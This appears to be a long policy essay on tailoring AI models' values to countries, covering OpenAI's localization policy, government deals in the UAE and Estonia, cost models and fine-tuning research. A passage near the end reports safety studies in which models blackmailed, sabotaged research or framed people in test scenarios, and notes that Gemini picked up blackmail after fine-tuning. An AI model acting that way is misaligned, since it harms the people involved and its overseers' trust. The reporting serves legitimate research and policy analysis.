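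A builder who sincerely wanted to follow a country's citizens would still find them divided. Social scientists disagree about how much nationality matters. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), who defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit. Their own results give some support to each side. Country explained about as much of the variation in how well models matched a person as 15 social characteristics combined, and adding country to those characteristics explained considerably more. A version tuned to the average Bulgarian might suit a devout pensioner in a village better than the global model does, but a graduate in Sofia worse.

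Waldfogel's research complicates the case for national models, because the black and white listeners he studied lived in the same cities. If a majority's tastes can crowd out a minority's in a global market, they can also do so in a national one. India has more than 1,600 languages and dialects, but the first language model from BharatGen, a federal government project, covers 19 Indian language variations. A member of an unpopular minority may even prefer a model from a distant company that has never heard of her group to one from a national developer with firm views about it.

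### Keeping up

Small builders also struggle to match the leading models. The Qwen-based Russian models are missing from international leaderboards, and Kuteynikov and Popovets found them well outside the top ten even on Russian-language leaderboards, where they ought to have an advantage. BharatGen trained its model from scratch, with Indian languages making up a quarter of the data, but the model has only 2.9 billion parameters. Latam-GPT came out in 2026 but was built on a base model from 2024.

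Brookings doubts that Latin American institutions will keep paying for updates, or that the region can keep researchers who could earn more elsewhere. It also says developers are waiting for users, who are themselves waiting for better tools. Euronews reports that future training will take place on a supercomputer in northern Chile costing close to $5 million, which is modest by the industry's standards. CENIA's general manager expects it to take at least a decade to represent the region's full diversity.

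The Gulf projects have done better. HUMAIN announced its model about three months after MiniMax released the base model it was built on. In tests by its makers, Jais 3's small and medium models beat the open models they were compared with. Open weights let a local builder start close to the best freely available model, but the builder has to repeat the work each time a better one appears. Rich states can afford that, but the countries that global companies have the least commercial reason to serve are often the least able to pay for it.

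A Bulgarian version would be worth having only if Bulgarians differ from the global model on questions they ask a chatbot, and by more than the measurement error. The builder would have to ask Bulgarians what they think, rather than ask a ministry, and decide what the model should do when they disagree with each other. It would also have to check that retraining had changed the model's judgements as well as its command of Bulgarian. Someone would have to keep paying for new versions, or users would have to accept a less capable assistant in return for a more familiar outlook. Bulgarians would also need to keep their access to the global model, because otherwise they would be stuck with the builder's mistakes about them.

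## The case for a shared core with limited local changes

A company can keep most of a model's behaviour the same everywhere and allow a short list of changes in each country, as a middle option between one set of values for the whole world and a separate model for each country. OpenAI proposed this on February 6, 2026, in its policy on localization. The company argued that few countries can build a leading model themselves, and that governments want AI they can help shape rather than just a translation of someone else's. Under this plan, a school in Tallinn or a ministry in Abu Dhabi would get a leading model with some local adjustments, and OpenAI would keep control of the rest.

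The plan keeps the savings from a shared base model, and a restriction that Thailand demands need not apply to users in Australia. It also gives the company a written limit to cite when a government asks for too much, whereas a company that decides case by case can cite only its last concession.

### What may vary

The limits come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. Its "red-line principles" cover every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it won't let anyone use its models for severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to manipulate people, exclude groups or erode participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

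OpenAI makes some further promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. Users of these products should have easy access to reliable safety-critical information. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but OpenAI says "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, OpenAI must tell the user in the reply itself what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything it adds.

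The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which a model can drop when the context suggests it should. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. In consumer products, localization and personalization (adapting answers to each user) can override guidelines but nothing above them. A Saudi version of ChatGPT could therefore be stricter about swearing than an Australian one.

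These promises have two important gaps. The first is an exception for legal compliance, which OpenAI put in brackets in the Spec. Local law can therefore override even a binding rule. The February policy doesn't repeat the exception, but it promises to mark legal omissions, which implies that there will be some.

The second gap is larger. OpenAI encourages companies that use its API, and organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer promises, but it doesn't require them to. It reasonably says the promises may not make sense in every case, since a campaign group, for example, might want an assistant that argues only one side. OpenAI also expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market. But civil servants don't choose their ministry's chatbot, so they can't switch to a less restrictive one.

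OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that mostly concern teenagers and do not mention localization. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* highlighted a promise not to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and similar products. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it groups the rules around five values, including honesty and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged.

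Two smaller changes could matter for local versions. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on obeying "applicable laws" when it explains what root rules are for. Laws differ between Riyadh and London, so the same root rule could produce different behaviour in each city. The new Spec also has a default about following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That might only mean addressing a German client formally, or it might extend to assuming that a daughter should look after her elderly mother at home in countries where most people think so.

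### The UAE's ChatGPT

Albergotti first reported on the UAE's version of ChatGPT in Semafor, on the day OpenAI published its localization policy. People familiar with the project told him that the government version would fit the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. He expected it to speak the local Arabic dialect fluently and perhaps restrict some content. The public would keep the global ChatGPT.

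The claim that the UAE wanted the chatbot to follow the monarchy's political line comes from one unnamed source. It is evidence of what the UAE wanted, but OpenAI may never have agreed to do it.

But G42 is an unusually powerful customer. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. When Albergotti wrote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion. In November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

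A royalist ChatGPT would clearly break OpenAI's rules in the consumer product, because a political line changes the balance of an answer. But a version for ministries looks like an organisation's product, where OpenAI only encourages the customer to keep answers balanced. The red lines would still apply, but they forbid manipulation and persecution rather than bias. An official could probably use a royalist chatbot to summarise reports without crossing those lines. The case for calling it manipulation would be much stronger if the ministry put the same chatbot on a public website, where citizens asked it about jailed critics.

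It isn't clear what has happened to this version. OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, but Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) doesn't mention a specially tuned ChatGPT among them. The national oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's GPT models across its operations, and the sovereign investor Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments. A five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, covers government, business and education, and is broad enough to include a government ChatGPT with Emirati values.

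The fourth agreement shows how a government can adapt a model without changing the model's values. Abu Dhabi is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that these systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The partnership began early in the year, according to a senior official cited in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first pilot, on food imports, was already running when the parties signed. Each assessment can be traced to a particular rule, and officials make the final decision. The local content comes from the regulations the model reads, so the global model could presumably do this job unchanged.

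The pilot runs on chips inside the UAE, which still limits the choice of models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, doesn't support UAE hosting. Organisations with UAE hosting will keep the older GPT-5.6 Terra for now. Elsewhere, OpenAI plans to retire that model from ChatGPT's work and coding tools on December 23.

The UAE also has other suppliers. Besides helping to build Jais 3, Inception42 worked with Microsoft on Siraj, an Arabic model for government and institutional use, according to Al-Ittihad's *«إنسبشن 42» تُطلق «سراج» للارتقاء بنماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي العربية* (2026). This could weaken OpenAI's position, because a customer with alternatives can insist on its terms. But it could also make a political version of ChatGPT unnecessary, because a government that has its own model for speeches and public statements can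 use OpenAI's model for food imports without changing the opinions that model expresses.

### Estonia and OpenAI for Countries

Estonia's project is much less controversial. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods, as part of its education product, ChatGPT Edu. Most of this is knowledge and technique. A chatbot can take account of which proofs a class has covered, and give hints before answers if Estonian teachers prefer that, without acquiring Estonian values in any meaningful sense.

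History lessons are harder to classify. A curriculum determines which events students study and for how long. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, and a student from a Russian-speaking family may hear a different account at home. The occupation is a fact, and the global model should state it too. But if the school version also brings up the occupation in answers about Soviet architecture or postwar industry, it changes their emphasis, perhaps with good reason. ChatGPT Edu goes to institutions rather than directly to consumers, so the promise about balance may not be binding there.

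Both the Estonian pilot and the UAE's data centres fall under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments. Its first deal had little to do with values. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, in return for Emirati investment in American data centres. OpenAI described the programme as "rooted in democratic values", but that phrase doesn't require a model to behave in any particular way. A "sovereign AI" deal between a government and an AI company may cover only who owns the computers and where they are. It involves value localization only if someone will change the model's answers.

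### A border, a ban and a forbidden fact

Suppose two countries claim the same province and one of them controls it. OpenAI's policy works well as long as neither country has a law on the subject. ChatGPT can tell users on both sides of the border, in their own languages, who governs the province, who claims it and which claim other states recognise.

Suppose the first country makes it illegal to describe the province as disputed. OpenAI could leave out the rival claim for users there and add a notice disclosing the omission. Every remaining sentence would be true, but the answer would contain only one side of the dispute. Even with the notice, this would change the balance of facts, which OpenAI promised localization would never do.

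If the law instead required chatbots to say that the province belongs to the first country, OpenAI could add that sentence and label it as a legal requirement. Readers could then discount the sentence because it was compelled, so the government might well prefer no statement to a labelled one.

Banned topics are easier to handle. Albergotti gives the example of a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law, much like the notices social platforms have long used. The user loses the answer but knows to look for it elsewhere. Deciding what counts as promotion is difficult, however. Albergotti also points out that AI models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can sometimes get around their restrictions. A company that fears a fine therefore has a reason to train its model to refuse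 more than the law requires.

A gay teenager who asks how to avoid HIV should still get an answer, because OpenAI promises consumers safety-critical information. OpenAI makes an exception for legal compliance in its promise about localization, but not in this one. However, it doesn't explain what it would do if a law banned the health advice as well.

The hardest case is a law against stating a particular fact. A government might allow only its own figure for the number of people killed at a protest. If a user asked how many died, ChatGPT could reply that the law requires it to withhold casualty estimates. The user would then know that other estimates exist, so a determined government would probably ban the notice too. OpenAI would then have to refuse all questions about the protest, break the law or withdraw the product. Its policy wouldn't let it present the official figure as undisputed,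 although the exception in the Spec might.

The notices OpenAI attaches to responses can also get lost when people copy the text into essays, news articles and official reports. A student who asks for two pages on the protest will see the notice, but her teacher may not.

### Emphasis and the balance of facts

OpenAI allows tone to vary but not substance, so it matters whether tone can change without affecting substance. Sometimes it can, as when an answer about tax is chatty in Brazil and formal in Japan but still gives each reader all the information they need.

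Political answers are different. Suppose there are ten important facts about a king, five flattering and five embarrassing, and two chatbots report all ten. One gives each flattering fact a paragraph and puts the embarrassing ones in a single sentence at the end, while the other does the reverse. The two answers are equally balanced if balance depends on which facts they contain, but they lean in opposite directions if it depends on how much attention each fact gets. OpenAI's policy doesn't specify which definition applies, but only the second offers much protection, because a skilled propagandist rarely needs to omit facts.

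Word choice raises the same problem. A chatbot can say that police "cleared" a square or that they "attacked" the people in it, and a company could describe the choice as one of tone. Researchers could test this by showing the two versions to similar groups of people and asking them what happened, who was responsible and how certain the facts were. If the groups gave different answers, the company would have changed the substance.

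That test works only for questions of fact, and many questions about values involve few facts. For example, statistics can't settle whether you should move your mother into a care home. ChatGPT could stress family duty in one country and independence in another without changing any of the facts it gives. OpenAI says that locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", yet it limits localization in ChatGPT to language and tone. These positions are compatible only if advice about family duty counts as tone, or if the localized product is something other than the consumer version of ChatGPT.

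I think this leaves the policy weakest on the subject where the case for local versions is strongest.

### Catching a breach

Researchers can easily study marked omissions by asking the same questions in many countries and counting the notices. Unmarked changes are harder to find, because a model can give different answers to the same question even within one country.

Researchers need far fewer answers to detect a large local change than a small one. Suppose a chatbot mentions a government's jailed critics in half of its answers about that government in one country and in only 10% in another. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need about 20 answers from each country for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate fell only from 50% to 40%, they would need about 390 from each country for every question they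 tested. An independent group could collect that many for a few dozen questions. It would also have to use the same language and similar accounts in both countries, or it might mistake a difference between languages for a local policy.

Detecting a difference doesn't prove a breach, because outsiders usually can't see what caused it, as with Gemini's uneven refusals in India and Brazil. OpenAI also has another defence, because it concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec and that the public text may omit some details. If ChatGPT becomes gentler about a ruling family, OpenAI can attribute the change to a training error, and that explanation may be correct.

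Government versions are the hardest to check, because outsiders can't use them. OpenAI replies that people can always use the consumer product for a transparent experience. That helps a citizen who wants to ask ChatGPT about a new law, but not one who receives a letter from a ministry without knowing that a chatbot with a political line drafted it.

Other developers, including Google and Anthropic, also publish common rules. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue, with OpenAI's rules of action. Outsiders can test whether a model follows a rule against changing the balance of facts. A model that relied more on judgement might detect that an answer misleads people even though it breaks no rule, but outsiders would find it harder to show that the developer had broken a promise. Microsoft's work on Siraj offers a different solution, since a separate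 Arabic model can have local values without changing the company's main assistant.

### What the compromise depends on

OpenAI's approach could work in a country that bans a few topics and allows notices saying so. It would fail where the law requires chatbots to repeat official claims in their own voice, or where so many topics are banned that people stop reading the notices. OpenAI would have to refuse such demands even from a government that also invests in the company and hosts its computers.

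The promise about balance would also have to cover any government or school version that the public relies on. Otherwise, a state could get the model it wants by buying it rather than passing a law. Independent testers would need access to those versions, and OpenAI would need to publish what it changed in each.

People outside the United States would also have to accept the core itself. Someone who thinks ChatGPT's ordinary advice about marriage or old age is too American won't be satisfied by the same advice phrased in a local style.

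## What an extra version costs, and when it pays

If a customer finds ChatGPT's ordinary advice too American, the developer has to decide whether her business is worth the expense of giving her different advice. A local version can earn money by attracting people who would otherwise use a rival, or by keeping the product legal in a country whose government might block it. But the developer has to build the version, test it whenever the underlying model changes, and accept any loss of business elsewhere.

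Let N be the number of potential users in a country, r the yearly margin on each one (revenue minus the cost of serving them), and s the share of them who use the product now. Let p be the chance that the company will lose the whole market this year if it offers only its global model. With the global model, it can expect to earn N·r·s·(1 − p). If a local version removes the risk and raises the company's share by Δ, it earns N·r·(s + Δ). The difference is N·r·(Δ + p·s). On the cost side, F is the yearly cost of building the version, E the cost of testing each release, k the number of releases a year, and S the profit lost in other countries. The version pays when

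N·r·(Δ + p·s) > F + k·E + S

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10 million potential users worth $10 a year each, and 30% of them already use the company's chatbot. A local version would raise that to 32%. It would cost $1 million a year to build and $1 million to test at each of four yearly releases, and nobody abroad would object to it. If the government has no plans to block the global model, the local version adds $2 million a year in revenue and costs $5 million, so the company shouldn't make it. If there is a 50% chance that the government will block the global model, the expected gain rises to $17 million, of which $15 million comes from keeping existing users.

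With no risk of a ban, the version loses money. Any one of these changes would bring it to break-even:

| Input | In the example | At break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Potential users (N) | 10 million | 25 million |
| Yearly margin per user (r) | $10 | $25 |
| Share gained (Δ) | 2 points | 5 points |
| Releases a year (k) | 4 | 1 |
| Testing cost per release (E) | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Chance of losing access (p) | 0 | 10% |

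Cheaper training alone would not make the version profitable. Even if building it cost nothing, the company would still spend $4 million on testing to earn $2 million.

A 10% risk of a ban is enough to justify the version here only because the company has so many users to lose. A company with a 3% share would have to be certain of a ban to break even. Losing users in other countries can also make a profitable version unprofitable. With a 50% risk, the company in the example comes out $12 million ahead. If it also earns $10 a year from each of a billion people in other countries, it loses that $12 million when 0.12% of them leave in protest.

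The rule assumes that the local version removes the access risk completely. But a government might block the product anyway, or accept this year's version and ask for more changes next year. The version in the example would still cover its costs if it only cut the risk from 50% to 37.5%.

The company may also be able to get most of the benefit more cheaply. A filter that blocks a few banned topics might satisfy the government and secure the $15 million. Retraining the model to give advice closer to local opinion would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than the remaining $2 million. A company that localizes because it fears a ban will therefore often add restrictions but otherwise leave its model's values unchanged. A filter won't be enough if a government wants models to express certain values, as Russia's does.

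The $10 margin is probably too high for countries where most people use the free product. OpenAI's advertising business reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026). That would be $10 per user if ChatGPT had 100 million users, but it has far more. OpenAI also has to pay for computing out of that revenue. Still, advertising can earn money in countries where few people subscribe. In October OpenAI extended it to 26 more countries, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Pakistan.

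### The price of a training run

Developers rarely need to retrain a whole model to change its behaviour. The most popular shortcut is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. In an add-on of rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers, which is less than 1% of the original.

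Thinking Machines, an American AI company that sells fine-tuning, tested this method on Llama and Qwen models in *LoRA Without Regret*. On small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning, as long as the add-ons covered all of the model's layers. It became less efficient when the data exceeded what the add-on could store. The experiments didn't test values, but changing those may not take much data, because the values of the small model that Bhatia and colleagues studied shifted very early in training. According to Hugging Face's guide of the same name, which is based on the Thinking Machines research, LoRA needs about 67% of the computing that full fine-tuning does.

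A more important saving comes after training. One server can hold a single copy of the base model with many add-ons and serve users of all of them at once, so a Thai version and a Saudi version don't need separate machines. An outside firm may not get this saving. Together AI rents out computing for AI, and its *Pricing* lists a separate per-minute charge for hosting a tuned model on dedicated machines.

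Fine-tuning services usually charge by the token. In July 2026, Thinking Machines was raising its training price for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). In May, Together AI charged $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA training of models with up to 16 billion parameters and $1.20 for full fine-tuning of the same models, according to CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*. Together AI charged up to $3.20 for training models of 70 to 100 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse answers. OpenAI charged more, from $3 to $25 per million tokens, according to CostBench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026*.

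A training run costs roughly the number of tokens times the number of passes over them times the price per token. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's research on Claude's ethical behaviour, used training sets of between 3 million and about 85 million tokens, which is a realistic range. Three passes over the largest set would cost about $112 at the new price for the small Qwen model and $6,375 at OpenAI's highest price. Developers throw away many runs before they get one they like, and the newest models are larger than these. A hundred runs at the higher price would use up most of the $1 million building budget in the example, while a hundred at the lower price would cost about $11,000.

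Size is no longer much of an obstacle to fine-tuning open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* offers fine-tuning of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, to anyone who signs up. OpenAI, by contrast, announced in May 2026 that it was closing its fine-tuning platform to new users, in an update to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum. A bank or ministry that wants a retrained OpenAI model will generally have to persuade OpenAI to make one.

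### What Perplexity did to DeepSeek R1

Preparing the examples usually takes more effort than training on them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) counts this preparation as a separate cost from computing. It gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant, for which lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 questions. Employing ten people at $100,000 a year for six months would cost $500,000. Lawyers can look up most of the answers, but a team writing examples about caring for elderly parents would have to pay for a survey first.

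Removing another government's censorship is easier, because the censor has already chosen the topics. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that avoided politically sensitive questions or answered them with the Communist Party's position. According to The Decoder, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 multilingual prompts. It then trained the model to give factual answers and released it as R1 1776.

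eWeek describes one of the changes. When someone asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan. The retrained model gave a financial analysis, which included the risk that China would retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. An outside company had changed the model's political answers without DeepSeek's cooperation.

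The tests in Perplexity's *R1 1776* don't establish its claim that the new model is unbiased. They measured how often the model evaded a question or gave a sanitized answer. A direct answer can still favour the American side of a dispute, and the team chose its topics by looking only for Chinese censorship. Perplexity had the advantage of working on a downloaded copy of R1 that DeepSeek could not change.

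### Testing every release

Perplexity's tests give some idea of the minimum a local version needs. The company used more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human annotators and AI judges, and ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks to check that the model was as capable as before.

Suppose a developer does something similar in Bulgaria. Three local raters each read 1,000 answers from the new version and 1,000 from the global model, spending five minutes on each. At $30 an hour, their 500 hours cost $15,000. That is more than a hundred times the price of the cheap training run above, but far less than the $1 million per release in the invented example. Testing at $15,000 per release would cut that version's yearly cost from $5 million to $1.06 million, and the $2 million gain from taste alone would cover it.

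Finding small changes costs more. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 390 answers per version to each question, so comparing two versions on 100 questions would take 78,000 answers. Even with one rater per answer, the developer would pay $195,000 per release, and the version would barely break even on taste. AI judges can rate most of the answers for much less, but people would have to check their ratings, because a judge trained on mostly American opinions could easily miss an American slant.

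The developer pays for a local version again with every new base model. An add-on consists of corrections to particular weights, so the developer can't simply move it to a model with different weights. OpenAI keeps tuned models running only until it retires their base models, so even a customer who is happy with an old version may have to replace it. A developer can save money by skipping a release, but its local users then have an older model than everyone else. If they care more about ability than values, Δ could become negative.

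These sums still don't reach $1 million per release. They might if the developer also had to repeat its tests of medical advice, child safety, security and resistance to manipulation in every language the version supports. The need for those tests depends on whether changing the model's values on one subject affects its behaviour on others.

### Whether the new values stay where they are put

Kutasov and colleagues found that values a model learns in one kind of situation can carry over to a quite different one. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers then trained it on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave good advice. The rate fell to about 1%, even though the training covered only giving advice and the tests required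 Claude to act for itself.

Training on scenarios like the tests was much less efficient. About 30 million tokens of examples in which the model behaved well cut the rate only to 15%. Examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%, and it took around 85 million tokens of these to match the advice data. Training on test-like scenarios also did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour.

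Anthropic wanted Claude to behave better everywhere, whereas the maker of a local version usually wants to change some answers and leave others alone. Narrow examples have an advantage for that purpose. If a developer trained a model on examples of declining to criticise the Thai king, with no explanation, the model's advice about marriage might well stay the same. But a user might get around the restriction by asking for a short story about an unnamed monarch. Teaching the model reasons for deferring to authority would probably cover the short story too, but it might also make the model more deferential about employers and husbands. None of these studies tested national values, so this is only an inference from safety research.

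Other research suggests that narrow effects are common. Writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in limited contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had reported good results in *Teaching Claude Why* only seven months earlier. The two accounts are compatible because *Teaching Claude Why* also includes failures, but a developer can't assume that its own training will succeed.

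Later training can also remove a change. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents portraying badly behaved AI behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it hardly mattered whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles survived later training, though the companies used different models, documents and tests. Developers of a local version should therefore test the finished model, since a change that worked at one stage may not last.

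A developer can't rely on the same examples having the same effect on its next model either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different behaviour specification, and then gave both the same fine-tuning. The two models could end up with different values. So if a company revises the specification behind its global model, last year's Bulgarian examples might produce a somewhat different Bulgarian version.

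The most worrying side effect is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated unwanted behaviour that Gemini had after fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived scenario. Much of the blackmail came from the "teacher", the model that had written the sample answers. Deleting suspicious examples often didn't remove such behaviour, but for some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers did. If a local builder uses an AI model to write its examples, the retrained model could inherit traits that nobody can see in the text, so the builder would need to test it for safety as well as opinions.

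Testers may also be learning less from each answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a local version starts giving worse medical advice, testers could find it harder to tell whether the new values are the cause.

In *Training for Alignment* (2026), the MIT economists Gao and Wolitzky work out what a trainer should do when it can't train an agent for every situation. In their model, the agent follows its training in the situations the training covered and its own leanings everywhere else, but the training also shifts those leanings. If the trainer knows how they can shift, it should exaggerate the lesson in the trained situations to change the agent's behavior in the others. A developer who wanted slightly more family-minded advice would therefore teach very family-minded answers to a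 few questions, and some users would see a caricature of their own culture. If the trainer wants a method that works for many possible kinds of agent, it may do best to correct the trained cases without expecting the correction to carry over to others. Under more pessimistic assumptions, it may do best not to train at all.

Given this evidence, a developer would be unwise to test only the subjects it meant to change. It could run its existing automated safety tests on the local version at little extra cost and use human raters mainly for moral and political questions. Each release would then cost between $15,000 and $1 million. That range includes $250,000, the point at which the hypothetical version starts to pay on taste alone.

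### What falling costs change

Cheaper local versions make smaller markets worth serving. With the example's margin and gain in share, each potential user brings in 20 cents a year from taste alone. A version that costs $5 million a year needs a market of 25 million people to break even. At $1.06 million, it needs 5.3 million people, fewer than live in Bulgaria. At $200,000, it needs a million, so the company could consider separate versions for groups within a country.

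AI is already reducing the labour of designing the training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that worked on correcting ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best of their methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Agents like these need a test of whether they are succeeding. Public benchmarks exist for deception, and opinion surveys could provide part of a test for national values. But someone still has to ask Bulgarians about the questions that surveys leave out, and better chips won't reduce the cost of asking them.

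Total testing costs might not fall even if each round becomes cheaper. If the cost of testing a release halves while the number of releases doubles, k·E stays the same. A company with 30 local versions would also have to test all of them before each release, or let some fall behind.

Cheap training helps rivals too. Qian and colleagues model a market in which one company provides a base model and two competing firms fine-tune it. When computing becomes cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, but the two firms' profits can fall. A Bulgarian start-up might therefore build a local chatbot easily but struggle to make money from it, especially if the global company can now afford its own Bulgarian version. The start-up could still affect the global company's decision. If it would take users away from a chatbot with American values, part of the gain from a local version would come from keeping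 those users.

The losses elsewhere, S, don't depend on the price of computing. They may grow with the number of versions, because a journalist looking for an embarrassing contrast can compare only one pair if there are two versions, but 1,225 pairs if there are 50.

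## Whether customers choose models that share their values

In the invented example, the local version gained two extra points of market share. A real company would need to know how many people choose a chatbot because they like its values, and how much model ability, money or convenience those people would give up for those values.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,884 people in the United States, which Michael Heseltine and colleagues describe in a 2026 working paper, *Political identity drives choice of large language models*. Participants judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some saw the systems' real names and others saw neutral labels. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and uses them to set up a simulation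 of competing models.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid task. With only two equally good models, a 19.9-point gap would mean that about 60% of each party chose the model closer to its politics, compared with 50% if politics had no effect. Politics would then have changed the choices of about ten people in every hundred, five times the gain in the invented example. But the participants had just compared the systems, and none had to cancel a subscription to switch.

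A Republican who believes Grok is the most truthful model will choose it for the money too, so the payment doesn't prove that people sacrificed accuracy for politics. The paid task also came after people had seen more of the answers, so we can't conclude that paying them widened the gap.

The size of the gap also depends on how different the models seem. Törnberg and colleagues approximate it as g = tanh(αd), where α is a user's sensitivity to political fit and 2d is how much further the less congenial model seems from the user's politics, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The 19.9-point gap implies a sensitivity of about 2 if d is 0.10, or about 4 if d is 0.05, and the experiment doesn't establish which is right. Either way, doubling the perceived difference would widen the gap to about 38 points. A chatbot with obviously Bulgarian values might therefore attract and put off many more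 people than the choice between today's models suggests.

### Brand names and answers

Across the whole experiment, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Törnberg and colleagues' separate estimates of this loyalty for the two groups work out at about 77% for people who saw the names and 65% for people who didn't. Seeing the names increased loyalty, but most of it remained without them. People evidently liked the answers themselves, perhaps for their values, or perhaps because they were clear or short.

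Törnberg and colleagues don't report the party gaps separately for named and unnamed systems, so Republicans may have chosen Grok largely because they knew it was Grok. *AI's Political Architecture*, a blog post about research with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, gives some reason to suspect this. It reports that Americans who rated the major models of summer 2025 judged Grok's answers to contentious questions the most left-wing. A Republican who picked Grok for its conservatism at the time was probably relying on its reputation.

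The models' answers may match their reputations better now. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the research studio Convovo asked two newer models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. But Convovo used the models' APIs. The consumer apps refused the same request, so ordinary users would have had to notice subtler differences.

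Researchers can separate values from ability more cleanly by building two chatbots on one model. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) made a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from GPT-5.1, using different instructions and news sources. They let 293 American adults choose one after reading a list of the outlets each would consult, such as The Guardian or Fox News. Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did three quarters of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

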